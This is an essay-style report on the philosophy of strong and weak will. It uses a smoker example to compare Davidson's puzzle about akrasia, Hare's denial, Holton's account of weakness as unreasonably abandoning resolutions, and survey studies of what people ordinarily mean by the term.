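# Strong will and weak will: how agents hold to the goals they have chosen, and where the motivation comes from

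## What it means to have a strong or a weak will

People with a strong will keep to the goals they have chosen when other desires pull against them, and people with a weak will give those goals up too easily. Both are familiar from everyday attempts to stop drinking, finish a thesis or get out of bed at six. Philosophers since Plato have written about weakness of will, mostly asking how anyone can knowingly do the worse thing. Strength of will is also puzzling, because if people act on whichever desire is strongest at the time, it is hard to see how anyone holds out against a strong desire, or where the motivation to hold out comes from.

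In *Democracy and Education* (1916), the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that people ordinarily call a man strong-willed if he is "neither fickle nor half-hearted in achieving chosen ends", and call a weak will "unstable as water". Dewey thought strength of will depended on both foresight and how strongly the foreseen result moves a person to act. A strong-willed person thinks through the consequences of a course of action, including the bad ones, whereas a weak-willed person considers only some agreeable feature and drops the plan when the consequences he ignored arrive. Foresight alone is not enough, because someone can trace consequences in great detail, as a spectator might, and never act to bring them about. Dewey still thought foresight was the more important of the two, which is partly why he refused to count obstinacy as strength. An obstinate man carries on because he has started,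 and he avoids asking himself what he is after in case it turns out not to be worth having.

A person's "chosen ends" may be the ends she thinks best or the ends she has decided on, and these can differ.

### The smoker

Suppose a smoker decides on Sunday to quit the next morning. She knows she will want cigarettes badly all week, which is partly why she makes a firm decision instead of waiting to see how she feels. She throws out her lighter and tells her sister. On Wednesday evening, at a party, a friend offers her a cigarette.

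The smoker has various *desires*, states that incline her to act in one way or another. She wants the cigarette, she wants to be healthy at sixty, and she would rather not make a fuss by refusing. She also has a *better judgement*, which is her verdict, all things considered, on which of her options is best, though that verdict can be a bad one. Thinking an option better in a single respect is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of Jimmy, who thinks dry cereal healthier than chocolate mousse and has the mousse. This is not odd, because Jimmy has presumably weighed health against pleasure and decided that pleasure matters more here. The smoker differs from Jimmy if she has already counted the pleasure of the cigarette and the awkwardness of refusing, and still thinks it best to say no.

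Her desires differ in *motivational strength*, which is how strongly each inclines her to act, whatever she thinks of its worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele holds that how strongly people want something can differ from how highly they value it. He holds that nearness is one cause, because a reward close at hand moves people more than its value to them on reflection would justify. The packet a foot from her hand can therefore move her more than being healthy at sixty, which is decades away, even if she values her health more.

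An *intention* is a settled commitment to do something. It normally closes deliberation (by Monday she is no longer weighing whether to quit) and guides later planning, which is why she threw the lighter in the bin. A *resolution* is an intention that the agent forms partly to withstand contrary desires she expects to have. This use of the word comes from Richard Holton, who defends it in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003). Her decision on Sunday was a resolution. Her plan to take the bus to the party was only an intention, so if she took a taxi on a whim she was at worst fickle. A *temptation* is a desire that pulls against her better judgement or her resolution. The word also covers whatever arouses that desire, here the packet.

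Holton also uses the example of a smoker. Her case is hard because a single cigarette will do her very little harm, and smoking it leaves her free to quit tomorrow. So she can want to quit for good more than she wants this cigarette, smoke it anyway, and reason the same way about the next one.

### Two ways of failing

Suppose she takes the cigarette. She may do so calmly and freely while still thinking it would be better to refuse. Or the sight of the packet may lead her to reconsider. She decides that, after such a hard week, it would be more sensible to quit after the holidays, when things are quieter. By the time she lights up, she sees nothing wrong with it. She is then doing what she judges best at that moment, but she has abandoned her resolution because of the very desire she made it to resist.

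In this report, *akrasia* means freely and intentionally acting against one's better judgement, and *weakness of will* means unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to withstand. The smoker who talks herself into a cigarette has undergone a *judgement shift*, which is a temporary change in what she judges best when tempted. She is weak-willed but not akratic, because she acts on the judgement she holds at the time.

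The smoker who never changes her mind usually fails in both ways at once, because she breaks her resolution and acts against her judgement. Akrasia, or acting against one's judgement, occurs by itself when there is no resolution to break. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2012) describes a smoker who sincerely admits that it isn't best for her to go on smoking but has no plan to stop. Whenever she lights up, she acts against her judgement without breaking a resolution.

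Many philosophers use "weakness of will" as another name for akrasia. Donald Davidson, for instance, uses it this way in his well-known puzzle about how people can freely do what they judge worse, if they do what they most want and most want what they judge best. Holton uses the term more narrowly, for unreasonably giving up a resolution, so a person who gives up a foolish resolution need not be weak-willed.

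*Strength of will* is then reasonably keeping a resolution in the face of the desires it was meant to withstand. This does not obviously guarantee good judgement. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, raises the possibility of a person who is strong-willed in acting against her own best judgement. For example, a teenager might think that taking up smoking is stupid, resolve to do it anyway to fit in, and persist through a fortnight of nausea. He would have kept his resolution, but whether he showed strength of will depends on whether it can be reasonable to keep a resolution that one thinks stupid. People's intuitions about that seem likely to differ.

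### Resisting now and arranging things beforehand

A smoker who wants to get through Wednesday without a cigarette can refuse the packet when her friends offer it, or she can stay at home or ask them beforehand not to offer. Refusing the packet is *synchronic self-control*, which means resisting a desire while one has it. Sripada (2020), in *The atoms of self-control*, gives the examples of a famished person who doesn't eat, a person who stands still as a pit bull approaches, and a student in a very boring lecture who doesn't look at her phone. Staying at home or asking beforehand is *diachronic self-control*, which means arranging matters in advance so that a later desire does not arise or cannot prevail. The University of Virginia's *How Important Is Willpower to Breaking Your Bad Habits?* illustrates both kinds with social media, where one can resist the urge to look every time it comes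 or delete the apps.

Odysseus is the old example of planning ahead. He had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for their island. Most psychologists count this as a high degree of self-control, but ordinary speakers seem not to. Irving and colleagues (2022), in *Will-powered*, suspected that earlier intuitions about such cases were contaminated, because carrying out a plan to avoid temptation generally also takes some resistance in the moment, and they designed experiments to separate the two. Science News' *Most people say self-control is the same as willpower. Researchers disagree* describes one of them. Eighty-six people read online about a man called Mo who wants to eat less cheese. In one version, Mo gives his cheddar to his roommate for safekeeping and the next day begs for it in vain. In the other, Mo still has the cheese and is craving it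 when his roommate asks to use it for a sandwich, and he hands it over. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated Mo's self-control high when he overrode his craving and low when he begged.

This is evidence about how people use the word "self-control", and it gives no reason to think that resisting in the moment works better. Sripada, who worked on the study, tells people who want to keep their New Year's resolutions not to rely on resisting in the moment. This report will keep using "self-control" for both kinds. But the readers who marked down the begging Mo were responding to a real difference, which also matters for strength of will. A person can get the result she planned without keeping to the plan herself. Odysseus expected to beg for release once the song began, and he relied on the ropes to hold him when he did.

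*Willpower* is the capacity to resist temptation through effort, which a smoker would use to refuse a cigarette she wanted. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it is a separate capacity or just a name for what happens when the desire to refuse is stronger than the desire to smoke.

### Socrates and Aristotle

*Akrasia* is Greek for lack of self-control, and the dispute about it begins with Socrates' denial that it occurs. In Plato's *Protagoras* (in W.R.M. Lamb's translation of 1924), he takes up the common complaint that pleasure sometimes overcomes people who know better. His companions have granted that the pleasant is good and the painful bad, so he argues that a person who chooses badly has mistaken a smaller amount of pleasure for a greater one, much as near things look bigger than far ones. He concludes that being "overcome by pleasure" is a kind of ignorance, and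 that no one willingly goes after what he thinks bad. On this account, the smoker must have misjudged the cigarette's value when she took it, whatever she told herself. The argument depends heavily on the premise that pleasure is the good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* list three papers from the last dozen or so years in the continuing debate over what Plato's view in the dialogue was.

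Aristotle discusses Socrates' denial of weakness of will (akrasia) in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*. He objects that it conflicts with experience, since the akratic man plainly doesn't think the act good until the passion is on him. But his own explanation, which distinguishes having knowledge from using it, partly agrees with Socrates. A man who is asleep or drunk has his knowledge in a sense, and so does a man gripped by appetite, who may recite the right words as an actor recites lines. A modern example might be a smoker who says "I really shouldn't" while reaching for a match. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was in a way right, because what passion overcomes is not knowledge in the strict sense.

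The opposite of akrasia is *enkrateia*, usually translated as "continence". The enkratic person has strong, bad desires but follows reason in spite of them. Aristotle distinguishes this person from the temperate one, who has no such desires to fight, and from the profligate, who pursues pleasure on principle and so feels no remorse. He also recognises two kinds of akrasia. Hasty people don't deliberate at all, while weak people deliberate, reach a conclusion and then fail to abide by it. Akrasia therefore includes some of what Holton would call weakness of will, and the Greek pair may not exactly match the modern definitions.

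For Aristotle, akrasia and enkrateia are states of character. Recent philosophers have mostly looked at single acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the two are easy to confuse. If the smoker refuses a cigarette on Wednesday after giving in at twenty earlier parties, he performs a strong-willed act but may not have a strong-willed character. A person can also have a strong-willed character and perform few strong-willed acts, and there is some evidence that this is common. Psychologists measure self-control as a trait with questionnaires, asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I am good at resisting temptations". Science News reports an analysis of about 100 studies, with almost 33,000 participants, in which high scorers were no better than others at resisting temptation in the moment, but reported having habits and routines. In another study, researchers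 paged over 200 people several times a day to ask about their desires, and high scorers reported weaker desires and less temptation. These are self-reports, and people who are proud of their discipline may be slow to admit to cravings. But if the findings are roughly right, many people who are considered strong-willed perform few strong-willed acts, and are closer to Aristotle's temperate man than the word "willpower" suggests.

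### Where the smoker's motivation might come from

Now suppose she refuses while the craving is at full strength. Something motivated her to refuse. Did that motivation have to be "self-supplied", meaning that it came from her? The term has at least three meanings.

It can mean that her own act of will produced the motivation. She finds that her wish to smoke outweighs all her motives for refusing, so she makes an effort, and the effort gives her new motivation to refuse.

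It can mean that she endorses the motivation as her own. She refuses because she wants to see her daughter grow up. She didn't choose that desire and couldn't get rid of it if she tried, but she endorses it, whereas she regards the craving as a nuisance she is stuck with.

It can also mean that the motivation does not depend on outside reward or pressure. She refuses because she likes being able to run upstairs, and would still refuse if her employer cancelled its bonus for non-smokers. In *Dewey on Education*, Dewey applied this contrast to the classroom. He complained that teachers who prized sheer effort only replaced the pupil's interest in the material with fear of the teacher or hope of a future reward, and that they did not in practice produce the vigorous characters they promised.

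Motivation can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. If a smoker strains to refuse a cigarette for the sake of a bonus, an act of will may be producing her motivation, but that motivation still depends on an outside reward. Her craving doesn't depend on reward or pressure, but she doesn't endorse it.

Whether persistence requires self-supplied motivation depends on what "self-supplied" means. If it means produced by an act of will, the question is about mechanism, and asks whether the desires and resolution a smoker already had when she arrived at a party are enough to explain why she refused a cigarette there. If it means endorsed by the agent, the question is largely about what should count as *her* persisting. A smoker who refuses purely because she dreads her mother's scorn, and who despises that dread in herself, has stayed off cigarettes, but it is unclear whether to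 credit her with a strong will. If it means independent of outside reward and pressure, the question is mostly an empirical one about how long bonuses and watchful relatives can keep a person going, and the answer could easily be different for a week and for ten years. Dewey doubted that duty without interest would carry anyone far, and observed that nobody hiring a lawyer hopes to find one who dislikes the work.

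## Acting against one's own better judgement

Akrasia seems to be common. Most people would probably admit that they did something in the past week while thinking it would be better not to. Yet two plausible beliefs about judging, wanting and acting seem, when combined, to imply that akrasia never happens.

### Three claims that seem inconsistent

Davidson (1970), in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, gave this puzzle the form that philosophers still use. He calls akratic acts "incontinent". On his definition, a person acts incontinently in doing *x* if she does *x* intentionally, believes that some alternative *y* is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do *y*. The puzzle consists of three claims:

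- If a person judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, then she wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*.
- If she wants to do *x* more than *y*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *x* if she does either of them intentionally.
- There are incontinent acts.

Suppose the smoker at the party judges that refusing would be better than smoking. Then she wants to refuse more than she wants to smoke. She believes she is free to do either, so if she does one of them intentionally, she refuses. Yet there she is, smoking intentionally. (The word "intentionally" keeps accidents out of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent checking on a sleeping baby sneezes and hits the light switch, which is not akratic.)

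Davidson found all three claims close to self-evident. A person who acts intentionally acts for a reason, and so sees something good in what she does. It is then easy to conclude that, of two acts, she does the one she thinks better.

The obvious response is that people often don't want to do what they think they ought to do. Davidson replied that this restricts "wanting" to what a person finds attractive for herself. In a broader sense, he argued, someone who sincerely believes she ought to do something must have some inclination to do it. He admitted that he couldn't prove this without begging the question, but said the puzzle would return for any word that could convincingly replace "wants" in both claims.

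He also wanted to separate akrasia from the idea of pleasure defeating duty. In his example, he is relaxing in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, and getting up would spoil his calm and perhaps his sleep, so he judges it better to stay in bed. Then he gets up and brushes them. The act is akratic even though he acts from duty, so unruly appetites can't explain every case.

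### Hare's denial

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare had already rejected the claim that akratic acts exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, value judgements are for guiding conduct, so they must logically settle what a person is to do. Hare held that no description of the world could settle this, only a command to oneself such as "Let me refuse". So "I ought to refuse" entails "Let me refuse", and anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement must also accept the command. But sincerely accepting a command to oneself involves carrying it out when the time comes, if one is physically and psychologically able to. On Hare's account, then, if the smoker could have refused and didn't, she did not really think she ought to refuse.

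Hare held that, by definition, people always do what they think they ought to do, if they can. This is stronger than saying that a person's smoking is good evidence of what she thinks she ought to do.

He therefore had to redescribe every apparent case of akrasia. He thought some people can't help what they do, such as Medea, whom he took to be helpless against her own emotions. Others use "ought" in what he called an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what most people or the recognised authorities would say. A smoker who says "I know I ought to refuse" might mean only that her doctor would say she ought to.

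On Hare's theory, people who act against their principles either are unable to do otherwise or are breaking principles that are really someone else's. Both things happen, but neither seems to fit a case that J. L. Austin described, in which he takes two segments of an ice-cream pudding at a college dinner when there is only one for each person. He doesn't snatch them or wolf them down, and he remarks that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Nothing suggests that he was unable to take only one or, if taking two was against his principles, that they were really someone else's. Hare's theory seems to be the only reason to insist that one or the other must be true.

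Hare's best argument was that the alternative is worse, because if value judgements had no special connection with action, thinking an act best and not doing it would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the vicinity and picking up another. Michael Bratman similarly argued that, on such a view, working out what is best to do would matter only to people who happened to care about it, as working out what is chic does. This seems wrong, since people very often work out what is best in order to decide what to do. So a good account must connect judgement and action closely enough to make akrasia strange, but not so closely as to make it impossible.

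Hare also took the puzzle as evidence for his view of what moral judgements mean. Davidson thought this was a confusion, because the puzzle comes from a link between *making* a judgement and wanting something, whatever the judgement means. Someone who took "better" to mean "more pleasant" would face the same puzzle if she also thought people always want most what they believe will be most pleasant.

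### Davidson's solution

Davidson kept all three claims and denied that they conflict. He started with a problem in weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain very likely, and a red sky at night makes it very unlikely. On an evening with both, a forecaster who treated each as a rule would have to conclude that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. The solution is to treat each as a relation between evidence and a prediction. The forecaster can then accept both relations without yet predicting anything.

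Davidson treated reasons for action in the same way. He wrote a judgement about a reason as pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*), where "pf" is short for "prima facie". This means roughly that *a* looks better than *b* in the light of reason *r*. A judgement about what is best all things considered has the same form, with *r* replaced by *e*, everything the person takes to be relevant. That judgement is still conditional on *e*, so pf(refusing is better than smoking, *e*) does not logically imply that refusing is better than smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who makes such a judgement to a detective who thinks his evidence on balance points to the colonel but has not yet concluded that the colonel did it.

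On Davidson's account, only an unconditional judgement ("refusing is better") brings the stronger desire with it. The akratic smoker judges that refusing is better in light of all her reasons, but she concludes unconditionally that smoking is better, so she smokes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who judges it best not to eat a cake in view of everything, including her health, but best to eat it in view of how delicious it is. She is akratic if she draws her unconditional conclusion from the deliciousness alone.

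Davidson tried to explain how a smoker can think that all her reasons together favour refusing a cigarette, yet not conclude that refusing is better. He argued that a person's beliefs and values can cause a judgement without being her reasons for it, so they may together support one course of action and still cause her to reject it. The smoker has not contradicted herself, but she has violated what Davidson calls the *principle of continence*, which is to "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". This principle resembles the rule that one should believe the hypothesis that all the available evidence supports. The smoker has a reason to smoke, since she expects to enjoy it, but she has no reason for letting that reason prevail over better ones. Davidson therefore thought that she could not fully understand her own action.

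Bratman objected with the case of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have reached the unconditional conclusion and to be acting against it, which Davidson's first two claims rule out. According to Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* (2021), Robert Audi made the same objection. Davidson could say that Sam has only reached a conditional judgement, but this is uncomfortably like Hare telling people that they don't mean what they say. The reply is especially awkward for Davidson because he said he was certain that people sometimes act against an "unclouded, unwavering" judgement. It is hard to see how Sam's judgement could be unclouded if he has yet to draw the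 conclusion.

Michael Smith proposed a looser link between judgement and motivation, on which a person either has some motivation to act on her better judgement or is practically irrational. This allows for people who are not motivated by their better judgement and explains why they seem strange, but it does not explain what motivates them instead. Julia Haas tries to explain this in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*. She draws on research suggesting that people have at least three partly independent decision systems, one hardwired, one habitual and one deliberative. Which system takes control depends on how accurate its predictions are likely to be in that situation, not on how much reward it predicts. The deliberative system can therefore rate staying in bed above brushing one's teeth while the habitual system, which has a long record of success at bedtime,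 controls the action.

Haas explains Davidson's toothbrushing neatly, though she has to assume that a person's judgements come from the deliberative system. Her account of Austin is less convincing. She suggests that the sight of the pudding makes him stop considering the option of leaving it. But if he has stopped considering that option, it is unclear whether he still judges it better.

### Watson on weakness and compulsion

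An akratic act must be free, as well as intentional and against one's judgement. Some compulsive hand-washers may wash intentionally while thinking they shouldn't, as Encyclopedia.com's *Weakness of the Will* points out, but their compulsion makes it doubtful that they are free to stop. Similarly, if habit controlled Davidson's toothbrushing, one might wonder whether he could have stayed in bed.

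In 1977 Gary Watson argued that the akratic person isn't free either. According to Tappolet, Watson's argument begins by supposing that the smoker could have resisted the cigarette. If she chose not to, she had changed her judgement about what was best, which makes her reckless rather than akratic. If she tried, but not hard enough, she may have decided that the extra effort wasn't worth it, which is again a change of judgement. Or she may have underestimated the effort she needed, which is a different fault from akrasia. Watson concluded that she was unable to resist.

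He still distinguished weakness from compulsion. The weak person gives in to a desire that she could have resisted if she had developed and maintained normal capacities for self-control. A desire is compulsive if even those capacities would not have enabled her to resist it. On this view, we can blame the weak person for having failed to develop or maintain her self-control. This doesn't fit ordinary blame very well, since people usually blame the smoker for smoking and not, or not only, for having neglected her self-control years ago.

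In *Akrasia and self-control*, Wall (2009) rejects Watson's inference that someone who chooses not to resist a desire has changed her mind about what is best. He argues that the inference relies on a principle of "closure of evaluation", which can fail. For example, a smoker might think it best to refuse a cigarette without having formed any view on whether to make the effort that refusing would take. She can then choose not to make the effort and keep her original judgement, and the relative strength of her desires may explain her choice.

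There is also a blunter reply to Watson. If someone can act against her judgement that she should refuse, perhaps she can also act against a judgement that she should try harder. Watson wants an explanation of why she didn't try, and there may be none that makes her choice look sensible from her own point of view, but it doesn't follow that she couldn't have tried. People sometimes fail to recall a name they were able to recall, and they have no reason for failing. I think this is the best reply, although it gives us no way to tell whether a particular smoker could have resisted.

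Other philosophers distinguish weakness from compulsion by something other than whether the person could have resisted. Gorman (2023), in *What Is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, holds that a compulsive person acts on a desire in order to get rid of it, not because she approves of its object. A smoker who smokes purely to stop the craving would be compelled, and one who smokes partly because she likes smoking could be weak. Many smokers presumably smoke for both reasons. *Weakness and compulsion* treats compulsion as a cognitive failing, in which the person doesn't desire to do what she does and can't control it by choosing because she has a distorted view of what she is able to do. Either proposal might separate weakness from compulsion, but neither explains why the weak person didn't resist when she could have.

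### Whether akrasia is always irrational

Davidson thought that akratic acts are always irrational, because the person goes against her own view of her reasons. But that view may be a poor one. In a 1990 paper, Alison McIntyre discusses Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a slave, but doesn't. Huck's judgement depended mainly on Miss Watson's property rights, and ignored his affection for Jim and much else that mattered. McIntyre argues that a person can be more sensitive to her reasons than she is able to recognise.

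Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought it best to do a PhD in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should go on. Her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and the people who thrive in the programme are very unlike her. If she quits on impulse because of how she feels, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Arpaly considers a best judgement "just another belief", and quitting conflicts with that one belief but fits many more of Emily's beliefs and desires. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* in which she says that following one's best judgement can be significantly irrational when acting against it would be only trivially irrational.

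Arpaly does not advise people to act against their best judgement, and *acting rationally* (2019) explains why such advice would be hard to follow. If Emily quit because she decided her judgement was wrong, she would have changed her judgement and would no longer be acting against it. She may find out only afterwards that quitting was more rational.

Defenders of the traditional view can grant that Emily is better off out of chemistry. They object that she ignored her own conclusion that her reasons favoured staying, so something went wrong in her thinking even if things turned out well. This seems right, but it doesn't show that her action was irrational overall. That depends largely on why she quits. If she quits because she is restless, and she is restless because chemistry suits her badly, then she is responding to her real reasons even though she misjudges them. But it is only luck that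 she does what those reasons support if she quits in a temper about a broken kettle.

McIntyre came to think that her earlier work had neglected procedure, but in a 2006 paper she still denied that a procedural fault is enough to make an act irrational. She also noticed that, on the traditional view, a smoker who breaks her resolution can escape the charge of akrasia by rationalising, persuading herself that smoking is best after all. McIntyre thinks the smoker would usually do better to smoke while staying clear-headed about why she shouldn't.

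### The smoker who refuses

The puzzle is how anyone can fail to do what she thinks best, which leaves largely open how anyone succeeds. If Davidson's first two claims are true, success hardly needs explaining. The smoker concludes that refusing is better, so she wants to refuse more than she wants to smoke, and she refuses. It is then hard to see why refusing should take any effort. But if judging something better doesn't guarantee wanting it more, she may think it best to refuse while the craving is her strongest desire, and her judgement alone doesn't explain how she holds out.

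The puzzle also concerns a single moment, whereas someone who gives up smoking has to keep refusing for months, and her judgement may change during that time. Davidson acknowledged that the principle of continence "leaves the motives to us", and he quoted St Augustine, who prayed for chastity and continence, "only not yet". The hard part, he said, is making the principle one's own. He thought this no harder in principle than becoming chaste or brave, but he did not explain how people do it.

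## Giving up a resolution too easily

A smoker who talks herself into a cigarette isn't akratic, but her will still seems weak. In "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999), Richard Holton argued that philosophers had confused akrasia with giving up resolutions too readily, because the two usually happen together. He thought people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean only the latter.

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton imagines a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat, but who goes on eating it. Perhaps he keeps vowing to stop and gives in each time. Or perhaps he admits without embarrassment that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop. He is akratic either way, but Holton thinks we would call him weak-willed only if he keeps vowing to stop. The unrepentant meat-eater has a fault, possibly a worse one, but he has no resolution to break.

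If this is right, weakness of will is much less mysterious than akrasia, since it is easy to see how a desire that grows during the week could overcome a decision made on Sunday.

### The parts of the definition

Each part of Holton's definition (unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires one formed it to defeat) excludes cases that would otherwise count.

The definition mentions resolutions because people often drop ordinary intentions without being weak-willed. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then prefers another is at worst fickle, because she didn't make the plan to resist a later desire to eat elsewhere. But if she resolves at lunchtime to work that evening, expecting to want something else more by then, and goes out because she feels like it, Holton thinks she is open to the more serious charge of being weak-willed. The words "I'll work tonight" could express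 either kind of intention, so other people often can't tell whether someone who changes her plans is weak-willed or only fickle.

For an agent to be weak-willed, the desire that defeats her resolution must also be of the kind she made it to resist. Holton credits this point to Alison McIntyre and says he missed it in 1999. Suppose a director offers a woman who has quit smoking a part that requires her to smoke on stage. If she accepts out of ambition, she may be making a mistake, but she isn't weak-willed, because she never resolved to withstand ambition. Abram Feldman's honours thesis, *Weakness of Will: Holton's View and a Criticism* (2013), discusses the case of Jim, who feels overcommitted and abandons some of his resolutions at random, including one to exercise three times a week. Jim is being foolish, but he didn't drop the resolution out of laziness, so he isn't weak-willed about exercise.

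The same condition covers people who change their minds about the facts. If a bad article persuades the smoker that cigarettes are harmless, her belief and her return to smoking may both be unreasonable, but Holton would not call her weak-willed unless her craving produced the belief. This exception probably covers many real cases, since people who want a cigarette are biased when they read about the risks of smoking.

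It is hard to say exactly what "because of" means here. A craving might keep the smoker awake, and she might spend the night reading research that gives her a good reason to revise her resolution. The craving would then have caused the revision, but not in the way Holton has in mind. According to Feldman, Holton thinks we understand the definition well enough to use it without solving this problem, but Feldman is less sure. Philosophers who try to define acting on a desire have a similar problem with indirect causes.

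Holton includes the word "unreasonably" because giving up a resolution is sometimes sensible. He imagines resolving to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like. After a day his thirst is far stronger than he had expected. If he drinks, he gives up the resolution because of the desire he made it to resist, but drinking is plainly sensible. Someone who held out for the second day would be stubborn rather than strong-willed, since holding to a resolution shows strength of will only if it is reasonable. Holton deliberately leaves "unreasonable" vague because "weak-willed" is vague as well.

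### Weakness without akrasia, and akrasia without weakness

Holton describes several ways a person can fail to keep a resolution once she starts to question it. Her desire may overwhelm her judgement, so that she smokes while thinking she shouldn't. It may corrupt her judgement, so that she now thinks it best to smoke. Or it may move her to smoke before she makes any judgement. She can be weak-willed in any of these ways, but she is akratic only if she still thinks she shouldn't smoke.

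For evidence that temptation corrupts judgement, Holton relies on experiments by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, in which children could immediately take a sweet they liked less or wait for the one they liked best. When the two were close in value, children under strong temptation lowered their opinion of the better sweet. But in a 2009 review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, May points out that the children did not reverse their order of preference. Holton says that a full reversal has typically happened by the time people give in, which goes beyond what the experiments found.

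*The varying rationality of weakness of the will* (Messerli, Fink and Reuter, 2022) offers some further evidence. Its 505 participants imagined either a colleague bringing in their favourite pastries a few days into a diet, or a favourite film coming on when they could be writing a job application. They rated how valuable each option was, all things considered, and then said what they would do. Of the 121 who said they would have the pastry or watch the film, 54 had rated the other option higher, and so predicted that they would be akratic. The remaining 67 valued giving in at least as much as holding out. Those of them who were imagining the diet would be abandoning a plan without acting against their own ratings. These were predictions about imagined situations, though, and perhaps some participants had never thought much of dieting, in which case their judgement hadn't shifted.

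If weakness of will is only a failure to act on one's judgement, someone whose judgement shifts and who acts on the new judgement is not weak-willed. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) therefore amends Michael Smith's theory by adding a separate rational capacity, "resolve", for keeping to one's intentions. A person can then fail to exercise resolve even when her judgement and her action agree.

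Akrasia can also occur without weakness of will, as in the unrepentant meat-eater and the teenager who thinks smoking is stupid but keeps his resolution to smoke.

### Objections to the definition

On the traditional view, whether someone is weak-willed is a descriptive question about whether she acted against her judgement. On Holton's view, whether someone is weak-willed also depends on whether she should have kept her intention. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (Dodd, 2007) draws attention to this normative condition and treats weakness as violating an intention. Without the condition, people could agree that someone was weak-willed but disagree about whether she was right to give in.

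The man who drinks after a day of terrible thirst would then count as weak-willed, which seems wrong. But suppose he gives up after forty minutes because his mouth is a little dry. Now he seems rather weak-willed, even though his vow was pointless and he loses nothing by breaking it. To agree, Holton would have to say that it can be unreasonable to abandon a resolution that there was no good reason to make. He could perhaps say this, since a slightly dry mouth is exactly what the man should have expected, but the definition alone doesn't settle the matter.

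Feldman objects that a person can be weak-willed by failing to make a resolution. On his proposal, someone is also weak-willed if she thinks an action best, knows that she would do it if she resolved to, and still doesn't resolve. This fits some smokers, who put off deciding to quit because they suspect that the decision would work. But it may also fit the unrepentant meat-eater, if he tends to keep his resolutions, and Feldman's amendment would then erase the contrast that made Holton's account attractive. The amendment might work better if it also required that the person avoid resolving because of the desire that the resolution would oppose. That would include the smoker who dreads losing her cigarettes, but not the meat-eater if he simply doesn't care enough about the arguments to act on them.

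Alfred Mele objects that a person can show weakness of will by acting against either an "evaluative commitment", which is roughly a judgement about what is best, or an "executive commitment", which is roughly a resolution. Since he and Holton disagree partly about what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", Mele decided to ask them.

### Asking people what they mean

*What in the world is weakness of will?* describes the studies that Mele published in 2010. He first asked about seventy university students what "weakness of will" meant. Eleven mentioned doing something you know or believe you shouldn't, and only one mentioned doing something you have decided, intended or resolved not to do. Mele then asked students to choose between two definitions. Forty-nine per cent chose acting against what you believe or know you should do, 33% chose acting against a decision or intention, and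 18% said neither was more accurate.

Mele also wrote a story about Joe, a smoker of forty years who judges on New Year's Eve that it would be best to stop that night. Joe tells his wife that he hasn't yet decided to quit and will have to psych himself up to decide. He never decides, and the next morning he smokes as usual, although he would have quit if he had decided to. Eighty per cent of participants agreed that Joe "displays some weakness of will", and 16% disagreed. Joe has broken no resolution to quit, so the result seems to count against Holton's account.

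May and Holton were not persuaded. They thought people are much better at applying a word to cases than at defining it, just as speakers can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the rules. Joe's story was also ambiguous, because readers might have thought he had resolved to make a decision and then failed to make one. When Mele asked other participants whether they agreed that Joe did *not* display any weakness of will, only 58% disagreed, when one would expect about 80%.

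They ran their own experiments, asking people how far they agreed that a character displayed weakness of will, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ninety-seven people each read one of four stories:

- Newman's doctor has told him to lose weight. Two weeks into a diet that he thinks best and has planned to keep, he eats several doughnuts. He violates both his judgement and his resolution.
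- Christabel, a married Victorian lady, thinks that an affair would be wrong and disastrous, plans to have it anyway, and does. She violates only her judgement.
- Rocky has promised his mother never to play tackle football and thinks it best not to, but decides to play. He then stays away out of fear. He violates only his resolution.
- Kima thinks it best to seduce a colleague, plans to, and does. She violates neither.

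Seventy-four per cent agreed that Newman displayed weakness of will, while 63% disagreed that Kima did. Half agreed that Christabel did and 33% disagreed. Half also agreed that Rocky did, and 27% disagreed.

These stories differ in many ways besides the violations, so May and Holton also gave 274 undergraduates a more uniform set. Carl wants to go skydiving, but thinks it best not to because of his doctor's advice. He resolves either to go or not to go, and then he either jumps or doesn't. The ratings were lower but fell into much the same pattern:

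| What the character violated | Mean rating, mixed stories | Mean rating, skydiving |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

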